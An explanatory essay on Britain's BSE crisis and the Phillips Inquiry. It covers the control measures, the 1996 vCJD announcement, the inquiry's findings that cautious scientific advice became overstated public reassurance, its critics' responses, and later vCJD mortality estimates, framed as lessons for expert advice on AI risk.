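# The BSE crisis and the Phillips Inquiry as lessons for expert advice on AI risk

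## What was the BSE crisis, and what was the Phillips Inquiry asked to do?

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", is a fatal brain disease of cattle that spread in British herds in the 1980s and 1990s through contaminated feed. People who ate infected beef could develop variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), a fatal human form that has killed 178 people in the United Kingdom. Between 1986 and 1996, British governments took precautions against possible human infection while telling the public that beef was safe. On 20 March 1996, ministers announced that people had probably caught the disease. The new government elected in 1997 appointed a public inquiry under a senior judge, Lord Phillips, to establish what had happened and how well officials and ministers had responded. The case is relevant to expert advice on artificial intelligence because governments must also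 decide what to do about AI, and what to tell the public, before anyone knows how large the hazard is.

### How the infection spread unseen

The prevailing view is that a protein causes BSE. Cattle, sheep and people all make this protein, called PrP, much of it in nerve cells. In BSE, some of it folds into the wrong shape, and the misfolded copies, known as prions, make normal copies misfold too. The damage builds up over years and leaves the brain full of microscopic holes, which is why the disease is called "spongiform". The animal then turns nervous or aggressive, has trouble walking, loses weight and dies within weeks or months. Because a prion is a version of the body's own protein, the immune system makes no antibodies against it, so the usual kind of blood test, which looks for antibodies, can't detect the disease. Prions also withstand heat that would destroy bacteria and viruses.

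That resistance to heat mattered because it allowed infection to survive rendering. Renderers cooked the parts of carcasses that people didn't eat, drew off the fat, and dried and ground the rest into meat and bone meal. Farmers had fed this meal to livestock since early in the twentieth century. It raised milk yields more than soya did, and the high-yielding dairy cows of the 1980s needed a great deal of protein. When a cow with BSE was slaughtered, its brain and spinal cord, the most infectious tissues, went to the renderer, and the resulting meal went into feed for calves on other farms. Some of those calves became infected and, when they were later slaughtered, added more infection to the meal. Nobody has established how the cycle began. The first source may have been sheep with scrapie, a related and long-known disease, or a cow in which BSE arose spontaneously. Dairy herds ate most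 of the meal, but this did not protect people who ate beef, because most British beef came from dairy herds.

BSE takes about five years on average to produce symptoms, and farmers sent most beef cattle to slaughter well before that age, so the typical infected animal looked healthy when it reached the abattoir. The number of sick cattle in any year reflected infections from around five years earlier. By the time vets recognised the first cases, the feed had already been spreading the disease for some years. For the same reason, cases kept rising until the winter of 1992–93, even though ministers had cut off the main source of infection in 1988. In 1990, nobody could have told from the rising totals whether the policy was failing or had largely worked.

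No test existed for BSE infection in live animals. Pathologists confirmed the disease by examining the brain under a microscope after death, and they could see the characteristic holes only when the disease was far advanced. Quicker tests on the brains of slaughtered cattle arrived at the end of the 1990s, but these also miss animals in the early years of infection. Inspectors on the slaughter line therefore could not tell infected cattle from uninfected ones. Unless people stopped eating beef, the only protection was to thoroughly remove the most dangerous tissues from every carcass, even if the animal had looked healthy.

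### The control measures, 1986 to 1995

The earliest suspected case of BSE came from a farm in Sussex in December 1984. A pathologist examined the brain of another cow from that farm in September 1985, but no one confirmed that it had died of BSE until June 1987. Meanwhile, in November 1986, pathologists at the Central Veterinary Laboratory identified a new disease in cattle from other herds. The laboratory belonged to the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food (MAFF), which both supported the farming and food industries and protected consumers. During 1987 the laboratory's epidemiologist, John Wilesmith, compared the histories of affected herds and found that meat and bone meal was the only plausible source they had in common.

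Ministers acted on that finding in July 1988 by banning protein from cattle, sheep and other ruminants in feed for ruminants. Pigs and poultry could still eat it. In August they required cattle with symptoms of BSE to be slaughtered and their carcasses destroyed. Farmers at first received half the animal's value for a confirmed case, and full value from February 1990. Slaughter kept visibly sick cattle out of human food, but not the larger number that were incubating the disease.

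To deal with those animals, ministers banned "specified bovine offal" (SBO) from human food in November 1989. The ban went further than the advice of an expert group under the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood, which had judged the risk to people to be remote. SBO meant the brain, spinal cord, spleen, thymus, tonsils and intestines of cattle over six months old, the tissues that scientists thought most likely to carry infection. In retrospect, the ban was probably the most important protection consumers received, although it depended on slaughtermen removing the whole spinal cord from each carcass at commercial speed.

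In May 1990 newspapers reported that a Siamese cat named Max had died of a spongiform disease that vets had never described in cats. Much of the case for the safety of beef rested on a comparison with scrapie, a disease of sheep. People had eaten sheep for centuries without any sign of catching scrapie, and BSE might well behave in the same way. Max had apparently caught BSE from his food, which weakened the analogy by suggesting that BSE could infect species that scrapie did not. Similar cases followed in other cats and in several zoo animals, including a tiger.

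For ten months after ministers banned SBO from human food as too risky, renderers were still legally turning it into feed for pigs and poultry. In September 1990, after researchers had infected a pig by injecting it with material from BSE-infected brains, ministers banned SBO from all animal feed. The ban also mattered for cattle, because feed mills often made pig, poultry and cattle rations on the same equipment, and residues of one got into the next.

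Until late 1994, it was unclear how much harm traces of contaminated feed could do. Researchers at the Central Veterinary Laboratory had by then fed calves measured amounts of infected brain and found that one gram was enough to infect a calf. Later work lowered the figure to a thousandth of a gram. Traces in a feed mill were enough to keep the epidemic going, though they had looked like a minor flaw in the 1988 ban. More than 40,000 cattle born after that ban developed BSE, most of them probably because of contaminated feed.

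The one-gram result also made small lapses in abattoirs more serious. During 1995 government vets making unannounced visits found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses that had been passed as fit for food. Meat processors used machines to strip the last scraps from bones, including the spine, and sold the resulting paste for use in burgers, sausages and pies, so people could eat spinal cord without knowing it. In December 1995 ministers banned the use of this method on cattle spines, seven years after the first controls on feed.

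### The announcement of 20 March 1996

The government had set up a unit in Edinburgh in 1990 to watch for any change in the pattern of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a rare human illness in the same family as BSE. CJD usually strikes people in their sixties and kills them within a few months. By March 1996 the unit had found ten patients, all under 42, who did not fit this pattern. Their illness tended to begin with psychiatric symptoms and last more than a year. The brain tissue that pathologists had examined contained dense deposits of protein, ringed with holes, that they had not seen in earlier British cases. The first known victim, Stephen Churchill, had died in May 1995 at the age of 19.

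The unit took its findings to the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC), the government's standing expert committee on BSE since 1990. SEAC had no direct evidence of a link with cattle, but it concluded that the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before the SBO ban of 1989, because the pattern was new and there was no credible alternative. On 20 March the Health Secretary, Stephen Dorrell, reported that conclusion to the House of Commons. The Agriculture Minister, Douglas Hogg, announced that licensed plants would have to remove the bones from cattle over thirty months old, and that meal made from mammals would be banned from all farm animal feed. By the end of 1997, experiments in mice had supported SEAC's conclusion by showing that the agents of BSE and vCJD behaved as the same strain.

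Beef sales in Britain fell by about 40 per cent almost at once. On 27 March the European Union banned exports of British beef to any country. Ministers dropped the plan to bone older cattle after little more than a week and instead barred all cattle over thirty months from human food. The state began to buy and destroy them. Between December 1997 and November 1999 shops could not legally sell beef on the bone. The European ban did not end completely until May 2006. France had kept its own ban for a time in defiance of the European Court of Justice, and Japan did not readmit British beef until 2019.

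Britain slaughtered about 4.4 million cattle to contain BSE. Vets confirmed the disease in more than 180,000 cattle, more than 100,000 of them by 1993. Far more cattle were infected than ever showed signs of the disease. Estimates from epidemiological models range from one to three million infected cattle, most of which people ate. Taxpayers paid several billion pounds, largely to buy and dispose of cattle.

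The number of human deaths is known more exactly. As of 10 February 2025, the National CJD Research and Surveillance Unit (2025), the successor to the Edinburgh unit of 1990, had counted 178 deaths from vCJD in the United Kingdom, the most recent in 2016. Pathologists had confirmed 123 of the cases from brain tissue, and the other 55 were classed as "probable". No patient was still alive. Not every victim caught the disease from food. UKHSA's *Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD) surveillance update 2024* (2024) records three cases among people who had received blood from donors who later developed vCJD. Until 2016, every patient who had been genetically tested had two copies of the same variant of the PrP gene. That year, doctors described the first case in a person with two different variants. In related diseases, people of that type can carry the infection for decades before falling ill, so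 the count may not be final. It is still far below the worst early forecasts.

### The inquiry's remit and procedure

The new government announced the inquiry in Parliament on 22 December 1997 and set it up on 12 January 1998. It was officially the BSE Inquiry (2000), but most people call it the Phillips Inquiry after its chairman. Ministers mainly asked the committee to establish the history of BSE and vCJD and of the action taken in response up to 20 March 1996, and to judge whether ministers and officials had responded adequately, "taking into account the state of knowledge at the time". The end date excluded the export ban and the mass slaughter. The committee was to report to the health and agriculture ministers and to the Secretaries of State for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The agriculture minister headed MAFF, the department whose conduct was most in question.

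Lord Phillips sat with June Bridgeman, a retired civil servant who knew how Whitehall departments worked, and Malcolm Ferguson-Smith, a medical geneticist and professor of pathology at Cambridge. Neither Phillips nor Bridgeman was a scientist, and none of the three had specialised in prion disease. They therefore depended on witnesses for the technical detail, but they also had no earlier position on BSE to defend.

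The committee could not legally compel witnesses and relied on their co-operation. In the first of two phases, witnesses explained what they had done and why, with the inquiry's own counsel asking the questions. In the second, the committee wrote to individuals it might criticise, told them the grounds, and heard their answers. It published statements and transcripts on a website as the hearings went on, which was unusual in 1998, and later added the full report and all the supporting evidence. Readers could therefore check the committee's account of a meeting against the minutes and the recollections of those present.

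The inquiry took longer than ministers had intended. Nicholson's *BSE Inquiry out in the open* reported that its report was published on 26 October 2000, after almost three years' work and a six-month delay. By then vCJD had killed 80 people, according to The Independent's *Portrait of a nation fed a diet of reassurances*, which put the cost of the inquiry at £16 million. Ferguson-Smith put it at £26 million in a speech the following year, reported by Just Food. His figure is probably more reliable, because it is later and comes from inside the inquiry. He feared that the report, at 16 volumes and 3,200 pages, would become a very expensive doorstop because too few people would read it.

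The phrase about the state of knowledge at the time limited how the committee could assign blame. By 2000 everyone knew that BSE could kill people and that a gram of infected brain could infect a calf, but nobody knew either in 1988. For each decision, the committee had to ask what the person making it knew, what that person could have found out by asking, and whether the decision was reasonable given both. It could fairly hold an official who drafted the first feed ban responsible for whether anyone had asked how small a dose might be dangerous, but not for failing to know an experimental result that was still six years away.

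## How did a cautious scientific judgement become an assurance that beef was safe?

The Phillips Inquiry found little fault with scientists for thinking in 1989 that BSE was unlikely to infect people. Its main criticism was that, over the next seven years, ministers, officials and senior doctors repeated this opinion without the scientists' conditions, and kept repeating it after its original grounds had weakened.

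### The Southwood report

In early 1988 MAFF asked Sir Donald Acheson, the government's chief medical officer, whether cattle with BSE could still be used for human food. Acheson proposed an expert group, which became the Southwood Working Party. Its four members were eminent in zoology, virology, veterinary medicine and neurology, but none specialised in spongiform diseases. They published their report in February 1989 and called the risk to people "remote".

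They based this view on a comparison with scrapie, which had never visibly harmed people who ate sheep. Like most researchers at the time, they thought BSE was scrapie that had passed into cattle through feed. But researchers already knew from laboratory work that an agent of this kind can change as it passes through a new species, and may then infect animals that had resisted it before. By the group's own explanation, scrapie had just passed through a new species, so the long experience with sheep was a weaker guide to the risk from cattle than it seemed.

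Southwood and his colleagues knew they might be wrong. If they were, they wrote, "the implications would be extremely serious". They added that these diseases take so long to develop that it might be a decade or more before anyone could give complete reassurance.

The group's judgement that the risk was "remote" also depended partly on other bodies taking sensible precautions, but its report did not make this plain. The group had written to the bodies responsible for medicines and for safety at work, because manufacturers used cattle tissue in some vaccines and because vets and abattoir workers handled infected carcasses. It assumed that those bodies would act, and it judged the risk that would remain once they had. The group had also softened its wording about medicines, since officials feared that parents would refuse to have their children vaccinated. One of the inquiry's lessons, as The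 Independent reported, was that a committee "should not water down its formulated assessment of risk" to avoid alarm.

One of the report's recommendations was hard to reconcile with the rest. It advised manufacturers to keep cattle offal out of baby food but did not explain why older children and adults needed no such protection. Ministers responded by announcing the specified bovine offal (SBO) ban, which covered everyone. But they presented it as little more than a convenient way to carry out the advice on baby food, which the inquiry thought played down a vital public health measure. Abattoir staff and inspectors could easily conclude that the ban was only symbolic.

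### From "remote" to "no conceivable risk"

In February 1989 the Southwood report gave ministers and officials a short, quotable judgement from independent scientists, and they cited it constantly. The inquiry found that they presented the low risk as an established scientific fact, although the report had offered a provisional opinion. They seldom repeated its warning about the consequences of error or its remark that it might be a decade before reassurance was possible.

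The death of Max the cat in May 1990 was an obvious reason to re-examine the reasoning, but the government responded with stronger assurances. John Gummer, the Agriculture Minister, offered a beefburger to his four-year-old daughter in front of press photographers. She turned it down, and he took a large bite himself. A burger was an unfortunate choice because burgers could contain meat stripped by machine from cattle spines. Acheson announced in the same month that everyone, including children and hospital patients, could safely eat British beef. In July SEAC advised him that any risk was minute and that there was no scientific justification for avoiding beef.

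Acheson's successor, Sir Kenneth Calman, renewed the assurance in 1993, after a dairy farmer had died of CJD. In October 1995 he again said that there was no scientific evidence of a link between eating meat and CJD, and that beef was safe. The Lancet's November 2000 editorial *The Phillips report on BSE and vCJD* noted the inquiry's conclusion that Acheson and Calman had been wrong to give the impression that eating beef carried no risk. In December 1995 Stephen Dorrell went further than either, telling a television interviewer that there was "no conceivable risk" from the beef then on sale. He announced the probable link with vCJD less than four months later.

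Meanwhile the scientific case for calling the risk remote had changed. In 1989 it had rested on BSE's resemblance to scrapie. By 1994 BSE had infected cats and several species of zoo animal, and researchers had transmitted it to pigs and marmosets by injection. SEAC reassessed the risk to people that year and still thought it remote, but its reason was now that the controls were keeping infectious tissues out of food.

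On the Southwood reasoning, a person who ate infected brain would probably be unharmed, so a lapse in an abattoir was a minor matter. The 1994 reasoning, however, made the safety of beef depend on abattoirs removing the brain and spinal cord from every carcass. The public never learned that the experts had changed their grounds. The change was easy to miss because the experts still used the word "remote", and departments anxious to avoid a scare had little wish to point it out. Had they done so, shoppers could have asked how well the abattoirs were doing the work. By late 1995 government vets knew that some were doing it badly.

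The word "safe" was ambiguous. A doctor who calls beef safe may mean that it carries no risk, or that the risk is too small to justify changing one's diet. Officials who chose their words carefully usually meant the second, but many listeners heard the first. Neither meaning conveyed that the claim was true only if slaughtermen and inspectors did their jobs properly.

### Why "no evidence" meant so little

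Officials and ministers often said that there was no evidence that BSE could pass to people. If evidence means a human case, the statement was true until March 1996. But it was little reason to think beef was safe, because human cases were unlikely to have appeared yet even if BSE could infect people. In kuru, a related disease that had spread through funeral cannibalism in Papua New Guinea, some people fell ill decades after they were infected. Most British exposure to BSE took place in the late 1980s, so a surveillance unit that found no human cases in 1990 had learned little about the risk.

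A small calculation shows how little the silence was worth. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose that a well-informed person in 1990 thought there was a 10 per cent chance that BSE could infect people. Suppose also that, if it could, there was only a 5 per cent chance that doctors would have recognised a case by then. Now imagine 1,000 situations that fit this description. In 100 of them BSE infects people, and in five of those 100 a case has already come to light. The other 95 look exactly like the 900 in which BSE is harmless. Someone who has seen no case must be in one of these 995 situations, and the probability that BSE infects people is

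95 / (95 + 900) ≈ 9.5 per cent.

The absence of cases has lowered the probability by half a percentage point. If there had been a 90 per cent chance of a case appearing by then, the same absence would have lowered it to about 1 per cent (10 out of 910). How reassuring the absence is therefore depends on how likely cases were to have appeared, which ministers rarely told the public. They could accurately have said that doctors had found no cases and did not expect to find any for years, even if the danger was real.

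The phrase also led people to overlook other kinds of evidence. Nobody could ethically feed infected brain to volunteers, so proof could come only from human victims. Until such victims appeared, the relevant evidence had to come from other species, and from 1990 much of it suggested that BSE had a wider range of hosts than scrapie. Although this did not show that people could catch BSE, it was a reason to raise the starting figure of 10 per cent, by an amount that could easily outweigh the half point taken off for the absence of human cases.

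### Secrecy, then sedation

Officials were restricting information about BSE before they had the Southwood report to quote. In the first half of 1987, senior staff at the Central Veterinary Laboratory limited what colleagues could tell outsiders about the new disease. They worried about exports and political reaction, and did not want people to compare the disease publicly with scrapie, so vets elsewhere in the country did not know what to look for. The laboratory published its first scientific description in October 1987, almost a year after its pathologists had identified the disease. The inquiry concluded that openness would have brought more cases to the laboratory sooner. Wilesmith found the link with feed by comparing the histories of affected herds, so learning of cases sooner might well have led to an earlier feed ban.

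After 1987 the government published a good deal about BSE, and the inquiry mainly faulted its tone and what it chose to include. Officials and ministers feared an irrational scare and shaped what they said to prevent one. The inquiry called this a campaign of reassurance, an approach "whose object was sedation". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says*, the purpose was to prevent consumer panic and protect beef exports. In a Commons debate on the inquiry's report in February 2001, one speaker traced the policy to a lack of trust in the public's ability "to understand complex issues of risk and uncertainty" (Hansard, 2001).

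The inquiry also found that the government did not lie. Ministers and officials told the public that the risk was remote because they believed it. The inquiry asked more than 270 witnesses whether BSE had changed what they ate, and most had carried on eating beef, which suggests they were not hiding a danger they took seriously. Even people who accepted in principle that BSE might infect humans felt "in their heart of hearts" that it never would, according to the report as quoted in The Independent.

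This finding clears people of deceit, but it makes the failure harder to guard against. Officials who had come to believe their own reassurance no longer had a reason to check it, whereas a liar would have known which facts it left out. They passed the same confidence on to the people who were meant to carry out the precautions, and the inquiry found that this weakened enforcement. Removing a whole spinal cord is tedious, and slaughtermen and inspectors who had heard for years that beef was safe anyway could reasonably treat a leftover scrap as a blemish rather than a hazard, even though removing the cord was meant to make the beef safe.

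Reassurance also affected how the government and its supporters treated scientists who disagreed. Richard Lacey, a microbiologist at Leeds University, argued in 1990 that every herd with a case of BSE should be slaughtered, and warned that Britain could lose a generation of people. A committee of MPs wrote that he seemed to have lost touch with the real world. Lacey's worst forecast was far too pessimistic, and officials had good grounds to dispute it. But he was closer to the truth than his critics on whether beef could infect people. By deriding the alarmists, officials made that reasonable question easier to ignore and riskier for other scientists to raise.

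### How the government used its committees

The first problem with relying on committees was delay. In February 1988, MAFF officials recommended that cattle with symptoms of BSE be slaughtered and kept out of food. Ministers were reluctant to pay compensation, and the question went to Acheson and then to Southwood. The Working Party gave the same advice as soon as it first met in June, and the slaughter policy began in August. For about six months, visibly sick animals could still enter the food supply while the government waited for experts to confirm what its own vets had already worked out. The inquiry thought that ministers could have settled this and some other questions faster, and at least as well, within government.

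The questions put to scientists were often too loose. Ministers had asked Southwood's group to advise on the implications of BSE "and matters relating thereto", which left its members to decide how far their job extended. They had to guess whether to propose what was scientifically desirable or only what seemed practicable, and readers could not tell which they had done. In 1990 officials consulted SEAC about slaughterhouse practices. The committee saw no need for further measures, provided that abattoirs followed the existing rules and someone supervised them. The scientists had no special knowledge of whether British abattoirs met those conditions. Officials were much better placed to find out, but they treated the advice as a complete answer, and machines continued to strip meat from cattle spines for another five years.

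By late 1995 MAFF was also using SEAC for publicity. At the start of December Sir Bernard Tomlinson, a well-known neuropathologist, said on the radio that he no longer ate beefburgers. On 7 December, according to The Lancet, ministers and MAFF officials agreed to enlist SEAC to help persuade the public that beef was safe. They invited its chairman, John Pattison, to write a letter to a newspaper, and the letter became the basis of a press conference a week later. Pattison expressed "a high degree of confidence" in the safety of the beef then on sale because of the measures in force.

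SEAC had just advised ministers to stop the recovery of meat from cattle spines, because vets had found pieces of spinal cord on carcasses. Pattison's confidence therefore depended on controls that had recently failed and the government was still repairing. He may well have thought the repairs would be enough. But a committee that publicly supports the beef market gives up some independence and will find it harder to announce a different conclusion later. The Lancet agreed with the inquiry that SEAC's job was to advise the government and that it should not have appeared to support the market.

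The editorial also noted the inquiry's finding that MAFF and the Department of Health had virtually delegated policy to SEAC. Ministers had an obvious reason to do this, since "we are following the scientists" was a strong defence against both farmers and frightened consumers. But a decision about beef involved questions on which scientists had no particular authority, such as how much to spend on reducing a small risk and how much farmers should lose. If a committee settles such questions within its scientific advice, nobody can see how it weighed them. A minister who disagrees with the result then appears to be rejecting science, even if the disagreement is about cost.

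The habit did the most damage in March 1996. Officials had known for years that the Edinburgh unit, which existed to detect BSE in people, might find it, yet neither department had prepared a contingency plan. Douglas Hogg wanted to keep all cattle over thirty months old out of human food, but his colleagues preferred to wait for SEAC. The committee was still settling its recommendations on the morning of 20 March, a few hours before Dorrell spoke in the Commons. Ministers immediately accepted its plan for deboning older cattle, but soon replaced it with Hogg's proposal. Scientists had in effect designed a national food policy in a few days, with little chance to check whether abattoirs could carry it out or shoppers would accept it.

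### What the inquiry recommended

The inquiry wanted departments to ask experts precise questions, and committees to explain their answers in language a layperson could follow, stating their assumptions and how certain they were. Where a decision depended on more than science, a committee should normally set out the options and their likely consequences, and leave the choice to ministers. If Southwood's group had written that the risk was remote provided that named bodies took named precautions, officials could have checked whether those bodies had taken them.

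Departments also needed enough scientific knowledge to judge the advice they received. The inquiry thought that officials should review a committee's reasoning, not just its conclusion, before acting on its advice. They could do this without second-guessing specialists on prion biology. An official with general scientific training could have noticed that the advice on baby food was inconsistent with the rest of the Southwood report, or asked in 1990 whether Max's death had weakened the comparison with scrapie.

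The inquiry held that the government could earn trust only by being open, including about uncertainty. It wanted committees to publish their advice and their reasons, and it warned against playing down a precaution on the ground that the risk was unproven, as ministers had done with the SBO ban. It also argued that the public should be trusted to respond rationally. The evidence from BSE on this last point is mixed. Beef sales fell sharply in March 1996, but this followed years of assurances that had just turned out to be wrong, so it is weak evidence of how people would have reacted to candour in 1989. Government practice was also slow to change. The Lancet complained that in October 2000, the month the inquiry reported, the new Food Standards Agency had lifted part of the ban on calves' offal without publicising it.

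Patients and parents took the chief medical officers, Acheson and Calman, to be speaking as doctors, but both worked inside the Department of Health. The inquiry found no "secure basis" on which a chief medical officer could act for the public when this would embarrass the government. The Lancet wanted the post to become independent of the department. Independence would have made it easier for the two men to speak frankly, although it might have reduced their private influence over ministers. It would not have corrected their judgement, since both seem to have believed what they said.

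Finally, the inquiry wanted ministers to have clear legal power to act against hazards that might turn out not to exist. The Independent quoted its report as saying, "Uncertainty can justify action." A precautionary measure is certain to cost farmers, renderers and butchers money, while nobody can yet prove the harm it is meant to prevent. Any of these businesses might challenge the measure in court, and if the law requires proof of danger, the government will lose or will not dare to act. Proof that BSE was a danger to people came only when people were already dying, after most of the exposure had taken place.

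## Have critics and later experience borne out the inquiry's conclusions?

The Phillips Inquiry concluded that MAFF's policy decisions had not favoured producers over consumers, though many people remember it as finding the opposite. It found more merit in the complaint about how officials communicated risk. But it noted that health officials, who had no farming industry to look after, had reassured the public just as eagerly. If the inquiry was right, taking consumer protection away from MAFF would not by itself have stopped the campaign of reassurance.

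### Did MAFF favour producers?

Van Zwanenberg and Millstone, two science-policy researchers, disputed this verdict in *'Mad cow disease' 1980s–2000*, largely using the inquiry's own evidence. They argued that MAFF mainly aimed to limit short-term damage to the food industry's profits and to public spending. They cited a minute explaining why the Agriculture Minister, John MacGregor, refused in February 1988 to slaughter visibly sick cattle and compensate their owners. He could not see where the offsetting savings would come from, and he thought the policy would hurt exports. Vets had recorded about 1,200 sick cattle by the middle of that year, and people ate most of them. Buying those cattle would have cost roughly £1.5 million, compared with £12–15 billion for slaughtering almost the whole national herd.

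Commercial reasons also limited the feed ban of July 1988. Officials considered banning ruminant protein from the feed of all farm animals, but rejected the idea because it would have deprived renderers of their main market. According to Packer's *The Politics of BSE* (2006), an account by MAFF's top civil servant from 1993 to 2000, renderers may have produced 400,000 tonnes of meat and bone meal a year, of which perhaps a tenth went to ruminants, so most of their trade could continue. They could also export the meal. Exports to the rest of the European Community doubled from about 12,500 tonnes in 1988 to 25,000 in 1989, and Britain refused a request from the European Commission to stop them. The Foundation for Science and Technology's *The BSE Inquiry* (2001), a record of a discussion with Lord Phillips, reports one view that Britain had broken no rule, since exporters did not sell the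 meal as cattle feed, but should have given plainer warnings.

The SBO ban is harder for the critics to explain, because ministers went further than their scientific advisers and imposed a cost on the meat trade. But the advisers had already softened their advice. Southwood explained in 1996 why his group had not proposed banning all cattle brains from food: "We felt it was a no-goer." He said MAFF already thought the group's proposals "pretty revolutionary". According to van Zwanenberg and Millstone, ministers acted only after learning that one of the government's own experts had privately advised keeping such offal out of pet food. Makers of pet food and meat products were about to remove it anyway, and ministers did not want the industry to upstage them.

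The critics also object to the choice of tissues. Nobody in 1989 had measured infectivity in the organs of cattle, and van Zwanenberg and Millstone argue that MAFF picked the tissues that were easiest to remove and least valuable. Lymph nodes and nerves throughout the body were probably infectious too, judging by related diseases, but slaughtermen had no practical way to cut them out. The liver might have carried a little infection, but it was valuable. Exempting calves under six months spared abattoirs the cost of splitting their carcasses to reach the spinal cord, although vets knew that ewes could pass scrapie to their lambs.

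Later experiments largely supported the list. They found almost all the infectivity in the brain, the spinal cord, the clusters of nerve cells beside the spine and the last part of the small intestine, and none in the liver. Apart from the nerve clusters, which stayed in the bone, the dangerous tissues turned out to be the cheap ones. MAFF could not have known this when it drew up the list, so its success owed more to luck than to its method.

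Its handling of the meat paste that machines stripped from bones is more damaging. Those present at a MAFF meeting in September 1989 recognised that the paste might be dangerous, but also that banning it would make it hard to defend leaving other suspect tissues in food. According to the minutes, they "agreed not to raise it". A few months later, environmental health officers asked for a rule requiring abattoirs to take the meat off a head before opening the skull, to prevent brain tissue from contaminating the meat. Ministers had qualms about the existing practice, but civil servants talked them out of a new rule. One official warned that people would next demand action on spinal cords, with "grave consequences for the industry and for the export trade".

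The inquiry's distinction between policy and communication does not hold in these cases. Officials avoided modest precautions because new rules would have cast doubt on what they had told shoppers and so hurt sales. Ministers may properly weigh the losses of farmers and butchers, since every precaution needs a limit. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone accept this, but object that ministers weighed the losses in private and presented the result as science.

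The behaviour of health officials is still the best evidence that MAFF's double role does not explain everything. The critics reply that these officials depended on MAFF for information. The chief medical officer first heard of BSE in March 1988, seventeen months after MAFF did. In 1990 SEAC drafted a paper for him stating that no scientist could give an absolute guarantee that British beef was safe. The draft was sent to both departments for comment, and a MAFF official then told ministers that "the most potentially inflammatory pieces of drafting" had been removed. But staff at the Department of Health had seen the draft too, so MAFF's control of information can only partly explain how health officials behaved.

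Comparisons between countries do not settle the matter either. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone report that governments that combined the two roles in one ministry, such as Ireland's, took fewer precautions than those that separated them, such as Austria's. But Ireland also depended far more on beef exports, which would have discouraged precautions however it organised its ministries.

Southwood, writing as a former insider in *'Too secret...too late'*, sided with the critics and judged that MAFF had been too optimistic and too "soft" on industry. The ban on animal remains in cattle feed was at first to last only six months, and his group had to press for a permanent one. However, he had an interest in directing blame away from the scientists, and *BSE in the UK* largely blames the Southwood report itself for the government's failure to communicate risk, because the report left its attitude to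 uncertainty implicit and so was hard to interpret. Millstone and van Zwanenberg (2001), in *Politics of expert advice*, argued that the group had served, partly by design, to give policy decisions "spurious scientific legitimation". The two explanations fit together, because officials can more easily use ambiguous advice to support what they already want to do.

### Packer's defence and Jasanoff's diagnosis

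Packer accepts that officials made mistakes but denies that they lied or covered anything up. He writes that until 20 March 1996 almost all qualified scientists thought BSE unlikely to affect human health, and that it is therefore unfair to judge officials as though they had known better. He adds that farmers in many countries had fed meat and bone meal to cattle for decades without anyone objecting.

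This is a fair answer to the charge of villainy, which the inquiry also rejected, but not to the charge of overstatement. In May 1990 SEAC told policy-makers that it would not be justified to state categorically that there was no risk to people. On 7 June the Agriculture Minister told the Commons that there was "clear scientific evidence that British beef is perfectly safe", though scientists had only judged the danger unlikely and had not shown that it was absent.

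Packer also maintains that secrecy was not an issue, apart from one incident in 1987. His critics can point to several others. MAFF was very reluctant to give infected brain tissue to senior American researchers. Officials kept the Public Health Laboratory Service, which monitored new human diseases, out of BSE policy because involving it might look like admitting a risk to people. MAFF also did not test a random sample of apparently healthy cattle from abattoirs, so it had no such data to disclose, though the results would have helped to show how many infected animals people were eating.

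The government had no contingency plan for human infection, and Packer told the inquiry that preparing one might have meant that "economic capital could be destroyed, possibly for no reason". Justice4Andy's *Richard Packer*, a hostile page by the parent of a young man who died of vCJD, quotes this evidence. Packer's fear was reasonable, since a leaked plan could have caused a collapse in beef sales. But sales collapsed anyway in March 1996, and ministers then had to improvise. Farmers Weekly's *EU beef ban 'a foolish measure'* (1999) reports his argument that the European export ban was foolish because Britain's controls were already satisfactory. That argument was weaker, since inspectors making unannounced visits in 1995 had found 48 per cent of abattoirs breaking the SBO rules.

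Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of how governments use science, looked for the cause in British political culture. In her 1997 essay *Civilization and Madness*, she argued that British government asked people to trust individuals of proven standing and judgement, whereas American agencies more often had to defend their reasoning in open, adversarial proceedings. When the trusted individuals proved wrong, the public had little else to rely on and turned to supermarkets, butchers and restaurants for guidance. She called this "civic dislocation". She thought institutions that had been open about their uncertainty from the start might have earned more trust in the end.

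The American record gives little support for the alternative. Aldy and Viscusi (2013), in *Risk Regulation Lessons from Mad Cows*, argued that the United States escaped a crisis mainly because its exposure was much smaller and it had years of warning. The US Department of Agriculture later prohibited a beef company from testing its own cattle for BSE. Trust in British officials may also have been more resilient than Jasanoff feared. At the 2001 discussion, a participant who had run focus groups said that a surprising number of people still believed the government would not call something safe if it wasn't.

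### Does the low death toll vindicate the reassurance?

When the inquiry reported, nobody knew whether vCJD would kill hundreds of people or hundreds of thousands. In *Predicted vCJD mortality in Great Britain*, Azra Ghani, Neil Ferguson and colleagues (2000) put the eventual number of cases between under a hundred and 136,000. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone quoted a range of about 100 to a million further cases, and HSJ's book review *The Mad Cow Crisis* repeated a worst case of 85,000 deaths.

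The ranges were so wide because the early cases fitted two very different epidemics. If vCJD usually took ten or fifteen years to develop, the victims of the late 1990s were a large share of everyone who would fall ill, but if it usually took forty, many more would follow. One speaker at the 2001 discussion used a cluster of cases in the Leicestershire village of Queniborough to argue that the incubation period was 12 to 15 years and that only a few hundred people would die. Others replied that kuru took longer to develop in people with some genetic types. The first speaker was right about the numbers, at least so far. NCJDRSU's *Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease in the UK* (2025) shows that deaths had already peaked, at 28 in 2000, and had fallen to five a year by 2005.

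Forecasters took longer to rule out a second wave. *Uncertainty in the Tail of the Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease Epidemic*, a 2010 projection, still allowed for another peak. The more recent *Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK* gives a 48 per cent chance of no further cases and about a 5 per cent chance of ten or more, assuming doctors have identified every past case.

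Surveys of human tissue are less reassuring. Researchers examined appendixes that surgeons had removed for other reasons, looking for misfolded PrP. *Public health risks from subclinical variant CJD* recounts that the first survey found three positive samples, or about one person in 4,000, and the second found 16, or about one in 2,000. The second rate would mean 30,000 silent infections in a population of 60 million. Several positive samples came from people with a genetic type that doctors had not seen in any confirmed vCJD patient.

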